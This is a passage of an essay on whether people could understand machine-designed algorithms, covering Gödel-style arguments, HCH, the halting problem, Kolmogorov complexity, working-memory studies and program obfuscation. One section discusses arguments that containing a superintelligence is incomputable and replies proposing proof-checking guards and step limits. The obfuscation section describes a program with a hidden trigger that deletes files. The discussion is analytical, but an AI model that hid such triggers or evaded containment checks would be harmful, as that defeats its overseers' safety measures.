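Chalmers thinks the weakest point in Penrose's argument is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, objects instead that Penrose seems to use a notion of truth that applies without restriction, even to sentences about truth. Such a notion leads to contradictions by itself, as with the sentence "this sentence is not true". If Penrose relies on it, the contradiction in his argument may have nothing to do with machines.

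The arguments of Gödel, Lucas and Penrose all assume that people are reliable in a way they aren't. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* calls this assumption the Infallibility Hypothesis, and notes that trusting the usual axioms of arithmetic is very different from trusting the people who reason about them. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because people give up a contradiction when they notice one. That describes slips well, but it doesn't cover someone like Frege, who contradicted himself unintentionally and had not yet noticed.

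Perhaps we could instead idealise people as correcting every mistake eventually. A clerk could, for example, first assert that every computer program runs forever, then run them all and withdraw the assertion about each program that stops. The clerk eventually withdraws every false assertion and never withdraws a true one. But the clerk will never know that many of the remaining assertions are true, so the ability to be right eventually is different from the ability to know that one is right. Hazen adds that a machine can revise its assertions in this way, and that the assertions it never withdraws need not match what any formal system proves. Lucas and Penrose overlook such machines when they treat every machine as a formal system.

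Paul Benacerraf gave another reply to Lucas in 1967. To write down a system's Gödel sentence, a person has to know the system well, and a system that captured human arithmetical ability might be too complex for any human to grasp. People might therefore be machines that cannot know which machines they are. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him construct the sentence. Their help would deal with the sentence's length, but he would still have to know that the system was consistent.

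Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, says that an idealised version of himself could not *prove* that it was a particular machine but could still have very good inductive evidence for it. For example, a program might match a mathematician on every problem that anyone tried. People could likewise have good reason to trust an algorithm even if they couldn't certify it mathematically, as with most things they rely on.

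### How much idealisation is too much?

Shapiro's main criticism is that the idealisation needed to apply Gödel's theorem to people takes the discussion far from any recognisable version of the question of whether the mind is a machine. A real mathematician produces a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a machine could print the same list from a table. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person *could* do, since they have not yet done everything they will do. But a person who produces theorems forever, without error, differs from a real mathematician in more than the length of their career. We would have to decide which new axioms they would accept after a trillion years, and nothing about actual mathematicians settles this.

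The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, reviewing the collection *Gödel's Disjunction* (2016), reports that Shapiro doubts there is a sharp, stable notion of what an idealised human could know. In the same book, Timothy Williamson argues that once we start idealising there is no principled place to stop, so every mathematical truth turns out to be provable in principle. We could likewise make the strong claim about algorithms true by adding abilities to the idealised human until they understand every algorithm, but we would then learn nothing about humans from it.

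Christopher Cherniak made a more general case against ideal agents in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Philosophers and economists often assumed that a rational agent draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. Cherniak argued that rationality requires only some of these inferences, because people have limited time and memory and would be foolish to attempt them all. Using a truth table to check 138 unrelated beliefs for consistency would require 2¹³⁸ rows. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need more than 20 billion years to finish.

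A defender of idealisation can answer that this is only a matter of performance. Anyone who can fill in one row of a truth table can fill in the next, and Turing's line of clerks would eventually finish. For this part of logic, the ideal mathematician has the same ability as a schoolchild, with more time. The answer doesn't work for accepting new axioms, because there is no procedure for the clerks to follow. Nor does it work for the assumption that mathematicians never share a misconception, because more time doesn't guarantee that they won't.

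Cherniak's argument also affects what we mean by understanding. People want to know why an algorithm works largely because they can't run it on every input or try every change. An agent who already knew all the consequences of the rules could predict the effect of any change without an explanation. Such an agent would meet the predictive part of the definition of understanding, but would not be doing what people do when they find that a sorting network first puts the smallest and largest items in place.

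### HCH, a tree of people

The third model gives a person imitations of themselves to consult, rather than a longer life or a better memory. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, described it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). A person has a limited time, such as an hour, to answer a question. They may put smaller questions to a machine that perfectly imitates how they would answer if they had the same machine to help. Each imitated person can therefore consult further imitations, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called the model the best precisely specified one he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also problematic.

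HCH keeps each person's speed, memory, ignorance and tendency to make mistakes. It removes the limit on how many people can work on a problem, and it assumes that waiting for an answer uses none of a person's time. Nobody could build the unlimited tree of people, but a finite group or a set of AI systems could approximate it.

Some tasks divide up easily. To add about a million numbers, the person at the top asks one copy for the total of the first half and another for the total of the second half, then adds the two. Each copy splits its half the same way, and after 20 levels each copy handles a single number. Nobody adds more than two numbers or needs to know what the numbers are for.

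For HCH to understand any algorithm, every hard question about algorithms would have to divide into smaller questions like this. The smaller questions must be easier than the original, and the chain must end in questions that someone can answer in an hour. The person must also be able to think of the smaller questions, which can be the difficult part. Someone who wants to know why the 19-step network sorts eight items can ask what is true after the sixth step, but whether that question is useful depends on the idea behind the network, which they don't yet know. The answers must also be short and clear enough for the person to combine them within their own hour.

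The tree could do without good questions by searching every possible text for an explanation, with each copy judging one text. This works for a formal proof, because different people can check different lines. But if it takes a year of study to recognise a good explanation, a copy with an hour will reject it along with the bad ones. The copies could try to divide up the year of study, each learning a little and writing it down for the next. They would then be like Turing's clerks, who forget everything except what is in the note. Turing had good reasons to think that notes are enough for calculation, but HCH requires them to be enough for learning a new concept as well. Experiments on dividing problems among people could test whether they are.

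Shared misconceptions are especially troublesome for HCH because all its members are copies of one person. Taking the majority answer from three copies can remove an accidental slip, but if the original person believes that seven eights are 54, every copy will too. Filling the tree with different people would correct that mistake, but it might not have corrected Kempe's in 1880, when nobody had yet found it.

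## What would stay out of reach even with unlimited time?

With unlimited time and paper, a person could follow any algorithm, but that wouldn't answer every question about it. Running a program for a thousand years without a result doesn't show whether it will ever stop. In 1936, Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every program.

### The halting problem

Suppose there were a checker, an algorithm that correctly determines whether any program will stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code. Contrary goes into an endless loop if the checker returns "stops", and stops if the checker returns "runs forever". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

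The proof holds no matter how clever or slow the checker is. It also covers a person who decides by following fixed rules, because a program could follow the same rules. It may not cover someone who brings new ideas to each program, but Gödel's disjunction doesn't settle that question.

Proving whether a program ever stops can be very hard, even when the program is short. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that tries larger and larger positive whole numbers in the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n above 2, and stops if it finds a solution. The program needs fewer than two dozen lines, and a schoolchild could understand what it does. But the claim that it never stops is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took over 350 years to prove.

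A program could derive everything that follows from the usual axioms of set theory and stop if it reaches a contradiction. Mathematicians expect it to run forever. If they are right, Gödel's theorem implies that they can't prove from those axioms that it will. They could prove it from stronger axioms, but then they would have to trust those. So a person can know what every line of a program is for and still be unable to prove that it never stops.

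### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on a program's results, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether that program has it.

For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any program sorts lists correctly. Given some program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts a list by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly if P stops, but never reaches the sorting step if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops, which no checker can do for every P.

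The same reasoning shows that no algorithm can always tell whether two programs do the same thing. So no general test can determine whether someone has reconstructed an algorithm correctly, or has modified it without changing the rest of its behavior.

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't prevent anyone from analysing a particular program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) makes this point about Rice's theorem. The short proof that the five-step network sorts four items is one such analysis. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

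People can also design programs to be easy to analyse. If a loop reduces a whole number at every pass and ends when the number reaches zero, it must stop. Software can prove automatically that some programs stop. Charlesworth describes a tool from a team coordinated by Microsoft Research that did so for some real operating-system code. Engineers could reject any machine-designed algorithm that didn't come with such a proof. They would lose some good algorithms, but the halting problem wouldn't stop them from checking the proofs they received.

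Many machine-designed algorithms, such as sorting networks and ordinary neural networks, obviously stop, because they do a fixed amount of work each time they run.

With enough time and paper, a person could also work out whether any program with a fixed amount of memory stops. If the program has 1,000 bits in total, including the record of which instruction comes next, it can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states. If it takes more steps than that without receiving new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. Every real computer has limited memory, so this method applies to any program on it, though the time required would be absurd. The halting problem in its strict form is about machines with unlimited memory.

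### Busy beavers

Telling whether a Turing machine will ever stop becomes difficult even when the machine is very small. Each state of a machine is a line in its rule table, with one instruction for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. The busy beaver value for five states is the largest number of steps that any five-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a tape of 0s, excluding machines that never stop.

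A five-state machine has ten instructions. Each instruction either stops the machine or makes it write a 0 or a 1, move left or right, and go to one of the five states. That gives 21 choices for each instruction, so there are 21¹⁰ machines, or about 17 trillion. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, somebody had to show that every machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

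This took 35 years. In 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues reported in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that about 40 machines still had no proof. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked formal proof.

Anyone can now determine whether a five-state machine stops on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that an undecidable problem can still have a solution for any given number of states. But no single method works for every number of states, so the methods must become more complex as the number grows.

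Some machines with six states lead to problems like the Collatz conjecture. It says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1. Nobody has found a general way to answer such questions.

One six-state machine, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 1.5, rounding down each time, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly runs forever, but as of 2025 no one had proved it.

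People found Antihydra by searching through six-state machines; nobody designed it for a purpose. Nothing in its rule table suggests multiplication, but people worked out what it does and why it probably never stops, and they can predict the effect of starting it from a different number. By most standards they understand it, but they have no proof that it never stops.

### Can anyone check that a superintelligence is harmless?

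Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a checker that can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Given some program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Since no program can solve that problem, the checker can't exist.

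They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a universal Turing machine can, and that at least one of its possible actions is harmful. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable". The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

The proof is correct, but it assumes a very strict definition of containment, in which the guard must block every program that would do harm and allow all others. A more cautious guard could allow only programs that come with a proof that they are harmless. It would block many harmless programs, so it wouldn't meet the definition, but it could still keep people safe. The hard part would be stating mathematically what counts as harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume somebody has already done.

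They accept that approximate methods could work with a small error rate. They also note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and nothing terrible has happened, but they doubt that this record tells us much about a superintelligence. They argue that existing methods of proving programs correct need restricted programs and inputs, while a useful superintelligence would have to respond to the whole state of the world. This is a reasonable practical worry, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

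CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can run any program too, but chooses which ones to run for a reason. CSER adds that a complex AI could still have unforeseen consequences.

Fox objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a machine does, and people also care about how it does it. He thinks a contained machine must not reveal dangerous information even while it is calculating, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a containment checker is possible. But Alfonseca and colleagues' argument doesn't need Rice's theorem, and it still seems to work under Fox's definition, because a program that runs another program, T, without revealing anything and then prints the dangerous information is contained only if T never stops.

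Fox is more persuasive about time limits. He suggests that a machine that took a year to answer each question wouldn't count as intelligent, so a definition of intelligence should include a time limit. If a guard shuts down every program after a million steps, it no longer matters whether T would have run forever. Someone who knows the input can find out what the program will do by running it in isolation for a million steps first.

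### Software as capable as its readers

Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, first published in 2006, is about whether people could understand software that matched their own abilities. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, he doesn't assume that people are always right.

He illustrates the theorem with a game. Two players read a program and try to decide whether it stops, and either may stay silent. A player wins by answering correctly when the other answers wrongly. A player can also win by answering correctly and proving both that the answer is right and that the other player won't answer correctly.

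Suppose humanity plays against some software, S, and has its code. Charlesworth assumes that for every program that S might receive, people can prove:

- whether S answers wrongly;
- what S answers, if it answers;
- that any answer from S is an attempt to say whether the program stops.

People can then outdo S on a version of Contrary that uses S as its checker and runs forever if S gives no answer. If S answers, it is wrong, and people can prove which answer it gives and choose the other. If S gives no answer, people can prove that it doesn't answer wrongly. Since any answer would be wrong, they can conclude that S gives none and that Contrary runs forever. So if people understand S this well, they can also prove that S can't solve every halting problem that they can.

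Charlesworth says that this version isn't rigorous, partly because there is no mathematical definition of a human. The theorem itself covers any agent that turns whole numbers into whole numbers, and it requires proofs in a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and meets some further conditions.

The theorem implies that if software has people's full ability to solve halting problems, people can't understand it in the way Charlesworth assumes. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* draws a similar conclusion about minds in general: either no program can reproduce human cognition, or people have a "blind spot" in comprehending such a program, or both. The limit also applies to any finite group of people.

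But this is a very demanding kind of understanding. To prove whether S is right about every program, people would have to settle a vast number of halting questions themselves. An engineer could know why S gives its answers, and what a change to its code would do, without being able to settle those questions. The software also needs to fail on only one program, which people built from its own code to defeat it, and it could still do every human job. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think people couldn't understand human-level software in the ordinary sense.

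### Algorithms with no short description

An algorithm might also be impossible to understand because no description of it is simpler than the algorithm itself. Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea precise. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object in some fixed programming language.

Something can look complicated but have low Kolmogorov complexity. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) gives the example of π, whose digits have no obvious pattern. The chance of guessing 2,400 of them correctly at random is 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰, but a short program can produce as many as we like.

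Most objects have no such program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than 20 bits, we need a program of at most n − 21 bits. The number of programs that short is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²¹ = 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ − 1.

Each program produces at most one string, so we can shorten fewer than 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) strings by more than 20 bits.

An algorithm can answer a million yes-or-no questions from a table with one bit for each answer. Fewer than one in a million of the possible tables have a description shorter than 999,980 bits. If an explanation has to let the reader work out every answer, then for almost all of these algorithms no short explanation exists, so unlimited time wouldn't help anyone find one.

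The counting argument doesn't show that *useful* algorithms lack short explanations. It gives every table equal weight, as if somebody had filled it in by tossing a coin, but people keep algorithms that do something they want. For example, a table showing which of the first million whole numbers are prime is useful, and a very short program can generate it.

Some useful algorithms may be complex because they deal with a complex world. A translation program, for example, needs many separate facts about words, and the AI researcher Shane Legg proved that sufficiently powerful predictors must be complex. But to know how complex an algorithm must be, we have to examine its task, since we can't work this out by counting all possible strings.

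A short description isn't always an explanation. "The first 19-step list, in dictionary order, that sorts eight items" picks out exactly one sorting network, but it doesn't show why the network works.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed up the opposite view as "compression is comprehension". Zenil defends this view by citing the laws of physics, which compress observations and let astronomers predict where a planet will be. The laws help because they are quick to use as well as short. The description of the 19-step network is short, but a person has to search through lists to learn anything from it.

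People also can't conclude that an algorithm has no short explanation just because they haven't found one. To calculate its Kolmogorov complexity, they would have to know whether any shorter program produces it. Some shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can determine which will eventually finish (the halting problem).

### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

Roman Yampolskiy uses several of these results to argue that people will never fully understand advanced AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that some of the decisions such AI makes cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

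His example is a neural network that decides whether to approve a loan, using a hundred facts about the applicant. If its explanation lists all the facts and their weights, it only copies the model. If it lists just the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed, and those two alone might have led to a different decision. He adds the counting argument: an explanation must be shorter than the model without losing anything relevant, and some strings can't be shortened.

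But an explanation can be short and accurate without reproducing the model. For example, a bank might say, "We would have approved this application if your debts had been £5,000 lower and nothing else had changed." Anyone with the network can check this by changing the debt figure and running the network again. The statement may be exactly true, even though it doesn't explain how the network treats other applicants. An applicant who wants to know more can ask another question.

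Yampolskiy objects that an AI limited to decisions it can explain wouldn't always make the best ones. That would be true if some of the best decisions had no short explanation. The counting argument doesn't establish this, because it shows only that most strings have no short description, and good decisions aren't random strings.

He also argues that some accurate explanations would be too difficult for any human to understand. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other justifications might be too long for anyone to read. He notes that people can turn a neural network into an enormous list of "if" statements, which someone could read without understanding. This illustrates the difference between following an algorithm and understanding it, but length alone would not stop someone with unlimited time.

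Yampolskiy therefore needs a barrier that time can't remove, and he returns to his idea of a minimum IQ. Nobody has scored above 250, he says, so any concept that requires a higher score is beyond all humans. But an IQ score compares a person's performance with other people's, usually under time limits, and doesn't measure what that person could learn in a thousand years.

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) gives a more mathematical argument. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have many more. Yampolskiy concludes that a human could never fully understand those minds, because of the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

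A person can understand a device that has more possible states than a human brain. For example, a 1,000-bit counter might start at zero, add one every second, and return to zero after its largest number. That rule describes the counter completely, even though it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 302 digits. A human brain, with its billions of neurons, may have even more states than that, but the same rule would also describe a counter with a quadrillion bits.

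A mind with fewer states than the counter can't have a different thought for each of the counter's states, as the pigeonhole principle shows, but it can understand the counter without doing so. Yampolskiy himself says that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. Given the current number on paper, a person can work out the next one. They also know that the last bit changes every second and the one before it every two seconds, and that the last bit would never change if the counter added two instead of one.

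Yampolskiy argues only from the number of states a system can have, but a counter can have any number of states and still be easy to understand. He could reply that a counter isn't a mind. To show that some mind is beyond human understanding, though, he would have to identify something else about it, such as behaviour that no shorter set of rules can capture or concepts that no human can form.

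## What do limited memory, attention and lifespan rule out?

A task can be possible in principle but impossible for any person to carry out. Some of the largest neural networks now have a trillion weights. Reading all the weights in one of these networks at one per second, without sleep, would take about 31,700 years. A person who read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 288 million of them in forty years.

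A person doing one multiplication a minute by hand would need about 1.9 million years to compute the network's first word, even if the network used each weight only once.

Sharing the work only partly helps. Eight billion people could split the weights among themselves and read them all in about two minutes. But unless a group can understand something that none of its members does, one person still has to hold the important parts in mind together, and people can't hold much in mind at once.

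### Working memory and chunking

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as the carried digit in a sum. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller observed that people can usually repeat back about seven items, whether digits, letters or words. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued that the real limit is about four, and that people reach seven by grouping the items or silently rehearsing them.

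An item can be a chunk, a group that the person already knows as a unit. Someone who has learned to read binary digits in threes can remember 101110010100 as 5624, which turns twelve items into four. The five-step sorting network for four items contains ten numbers, but a person who understands it only needs to remember "order the pairs, settle the ends, fix the middle".

Experts know many chunks. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master then placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak cites an estimate that chess experts know about 30,000 patterns.

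Skill at chunking is narrow. After more than 230 hours of practice, one student could repeat back 79 digits, largely by treating them as running times, but he could still repeat only about six letters. Chunking therefore helps with a machine-designed algorithm only if the algorithm contains patterns and somebody has had time to learn them.

### Experiments on people reading programs

Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, studied how people follow short programs in their heads. They recruited people online who could read Python and asked them not to write anything down. In one experiment, 15 people saw ten lines such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to give the value of every variable. They remembered about seven on average, more than the five the researchers had expected. Five people averaged nine or more. The scores may have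 been high because participants had no other task to distract them, though nobody was there to check whether they took notes.

In another experiment, 14 people worked through programs one line at a time and couldn't look back. Each line calculated a new value from earlier ones, and the program ended at the first mistake or after 11 lines. On average, people reached about line eight. Crichton and colleagues classified 48 of the 101 mistakes as arithmetic slips and 53 as swaps, in which someone used the value of the wrong variable. Swaps tended to come later, at a median of line 7, compared with about line 3.5 for arithmetic slips.

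We would expect an overloaded memory to produce swaps. But any wrong answer that a swap could have produced counted as a swap, and more variables allow more such answers. Some of the later swaps may therefore have been slips too.

In the remaining experiments, people could look at any part of the program, but only one line or function at a time. About half the time, they started from the end and looked up values as they needed them. With programs that were plain lists of lines, people who did this went back to each line 1.37 more times, on average, than people who read from top to bottom. They seem to have forgotten why they were looking something up.

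Pencil and paper would prevent most of these mistakes, so the people reading the programs were capable of understanding all of them. The programs were also random sums with no purpose, which gave readers little to group into meaningful units. The experiments measure how small a program can be and still require notes.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) examined machine-learned programs using a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. An "ultra-strong" learning system must be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than if they had only studied the same examples.

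The test was about a made-up kind of chemistry. Its hidden rule had the same form as "X is a grandparent of Y", which the students weren't told. A learning system called Metagol derived the rule from examples and wrote it as four short logical statements. Of 22 students who tried to find the rule themselves, all with some training in logic and programming, one succeeded. The other 21 then correctly answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions about new cases. After reading Metagol's statements, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Another 21 students, who read the statements without first looking for the rule, averaged 4.33.

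This is a large improvement, but the students may have followed the rule without understanding it. In an earlier experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students four programs about family relations and asked what each one meant. The 23 students who gave the wrong meaning for the grandparent program still averaged 5.04 correct answers out of seven, almost as many as the students helped by Metagol's statements. The 50 who gave the right meaning averaged 6.56.

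The students had most trouble with a program for "ancestor", which has only four rules but refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of somebody who is an ancestor of Y. Only 32 of the 78 worked out what it meant, whereas 54 recognised "great-grandparent", which had eight rules in its longer version. Students always saw the ancestor program last, so tiredness may have played a part. Still, a short program can be harder to understand than a long one. Training also matters. In a pilot study, most of the 16 computer science students, who had a stronger programming background, recognised all four programs.

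Later work suggests that machine-learned rules don't always help people. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes explanations that improve people's performance from those that worsen it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures that a machine-learned program does harm when a person learning it would have to search through more possibilities than working memory can manage.

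The conjecture builds on Michie's idea of a "human window", the range of programs that balance storage and calculation well enough for people to understand them. A table of the right answers for all 40,320 orders of eight items falls outside the window because it is far too long to remember, though it needs almost no calculation. The dictionary-order description of the 19-step network is short, but it also falls outside because it takes far too much calculation.

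Language models can write explanations in ordinary English, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that these explanations are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing which examples to examine next.

### Cherniak on programs too large to check

Well before machines wrote much code, researchers worried that people would be unable to understand some programs. Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) analysed why large, complex systems become incomprehensible. Cherniak (1988) argued that a program equal to a whole human mind would be too large and too interconnected for people to verify.

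Cherniak starts with a rough estimate of the program's size. A 70-year life contains about 36 million minutes. If a person spends a third of them in dreamless sleep, learns one thing in each of the others and forgets nine tenths of what they learn, they keep over two million memories. Words, facts, goals, faces and physical skills bring the total to about three million items, and Cherniak allows for as many as ten million. At 100 statements per item, ten million items would require a billion statements. He cites studies that found about one bug in every 100 statements of properly tested software. At this rate, the program would contain ten million bugs.

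Cherniak thinks the problem is how much the parts depend on each other, as well as size. A computer disk can hold as much, but its parts are nearly independent, so engineers can test a sample of them. In a program, 30 yes-or-no choices in a row give over a billion possible paths. The items in a mind also affect each other, since one mistaken belief can lead to wrong conclusions about many other things. Three million items form 4.5 trillion pairs, and checking one pair a second would take more than 140,000 years.

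A mind also has to use "quick-and-dirty" methods, which are fast and usually right, because perfectly reliable reasoning would take too long. Such a method is sometimes wrong, so nobody can prove it correct. At best, people can show that it works often enough in the cases that matter, but no one has a list of those cases. Many trained networks already present this difficulty. For example, there is no exact definition of a good answer to every question that someone might ask a language model.

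Some of Cherniak's evidence is out of date. He reported that formal proofs of correctness had covered only programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, a team finished a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. But 8,700 is tiny compared with a billion, and the engineers designed seL4 with the proof in mind.

Cherniak accepts that people could understand the general plan of a mind's program and any parts they could cleanly separate from the rest. He leaves open whether a simpler program might be just as intelligent. He calls it "cold comfort" that complete understanding remains possible in principle.

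His argument is more convincing about verifying a program than about understanding it. About two thirds of his three million items are personal memories. We can understand how someone remembers things without inspecting every memory, just as we can learn how a dictionary works without reading every entry.

### Understanding without reading every part

Engineers understand a computer processor in stages, rather than by studying its billions of transistors one at a time. They learn how a few transistors make a simple switching unit, how a few of those units add two digits, and so on up to the whole processor. Perhaps people could understand a network with a trillion weights in the same way.

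If each unit in a system consists of four smaller units, 20 levels are enough for about 1.1 trillion parts. Someone who wants to know why the system did a particular thing can read short descriptions of the four largest units, choose the one responsible, and do the same inside that unit. They would reach a single part after reading 80 descriptions, and would never have to compare more than four at once.

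If all the units are different, understanding the whole system would take about 370 billion explanations, one for each unit that has smaller units inside it. If the units on each level are alike, 20 explanations are enough. So a person could understand all of a system this large only if its parts repeat.

This method also requires each unit to have a short description that is accurate without mentioning what is inside. The units must affect each other only in a few known ways, or the descriptions will leave out something important. If the system's behaviour depends a little on everything, the search fails at the first level, because all four units are responsible.

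Some systems are understandable without such units. The molecules of a gas aren't organised into levels, but people can predict a lot about the gas from its pressure and temperature, because the differences between molecules average out. Averages are less useful for algorithms in which changing one digit can change the result.

Human programmers divide their work into units partly because they would get lost otherwise. But a search or training program keeps whatever scores well, so it will produce tidy units only if they improve the score, people reward them, or the problem itself divides up that way.

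### Surveyable proofs

Mathematicians faced a similar question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 patterns, and that none of them can appear in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five colours. The computer's work on the patterns took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check all of it by hand.

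In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs they can follow, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought we have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that these grounds come from experience with computers rather than from the proof.

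Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof only to check it, so an argument they have to check some other way can still be a proof. This seems right if the question is whether the theorem is true. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of it in 2005, which removed most of the remaining doubt but didn't make the proof any easier to take in.

Proofs produced without computers can also be too long for a person to check. Cherniak mentions one in group theory that ran to 15,000 pages and was done mostly by hand. He adds that very long proofs become less convincing as they get longer, because every step is another chance to make a mistake.

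People understand the overall argument in the proof of the four-colour theorem. They can explain why it is enough to check the patterns on the list, and they can work through any one of them. But they don't have a reason, short enough to take in, why every pattern turns out as it should. A person may end up in the same position with a machine-designed algorithm, understanding the plan and trusting a computer for the details.

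### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory is the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, the best known exact methods for finding the shortest route through a set of cities can need about twice as much work for each extra city. Checking whether a list of compare-and-swap steps sorts every input is similarly hard. Some people conclude that greater intelligence brings little benefit, since a smarter mind can solve only slightly larger problems.

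Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that complexity theory sets few practical limits on intelligence. Its results are usually about exact answers in the worst case, but approximate answers or methods that work on typical cases are often good enough. For example, people have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Two minds can also differ greatly in speed even if problems get harder for both at the same rate, and small advantages add up. Branwen calculates from their ratings that the chess program Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, in about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches.

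This is partly good news for people trying to understand algorithms, because a particular algorithm may be easy to analyse even if no fast method works for all of them. But the same reasoning suggests that machines won't get stuck near the human level, so they may produce algorithms that other machines can analyse but people can't.

Branwen also uses the example of an ant to argue that being able to imitate any computer isn't enough for understanding. An ant with "galaxies of notebooks" and billions of years might understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. People are better than ants at using notebooks, but they don't have that many either.

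### Programs that resist analysis

*10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what people or AI can do. In the comments, its author makes one exception, saying there are probably codes that even a superintelligence couldn't break. Cryptographers can use the same kind of difficulty that protects such codes to make programs that people can read but can't fully analyse.

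Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. A programmer can do this crudely by renaming variables and adding useless steps, but a patient reader can undo those changes. Cryptographic methods can make a program much harder to decipher, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem.

A reader can know what every line of a program is for without being able to say which input it will accept. A password checker, for example, stores only a scrambled version of the password, which is easy to calculate from the password but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to unscramble. The program scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored version. If the password is 128 random bits, a machine that tried a trillion possibilities a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, nearly a billion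 times the age of the universe.

A secret input could do something worse than log a user in. A program might sort every list correctly except one, which would make it delete the user's files. Someone who read the code might notice the suspicious comparison, but they couldn't work out which list to avoid, and no realistic amount of testing would find that list.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can disguise every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Cryptographers have since worked on a weaker guarantee: if two programs have the same length and always give the same results, no analyst with realistic computing power should be able to tell which of them a disguised program came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this for programs that do a fixed amount of work, under assumptions that cryptographers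 had studied for years but not proved.

Suppose somebody obfuscates one of two equally long sorting networks that work for different reasons. An analyst could test the result, see that it sorts, and even devise their own explanation of how to sort. But neither the analyst nor a machine, however intelligent, could discover which method the original used without an unrealistic amount of time, unless the assumptions behind the obfuscation are false.

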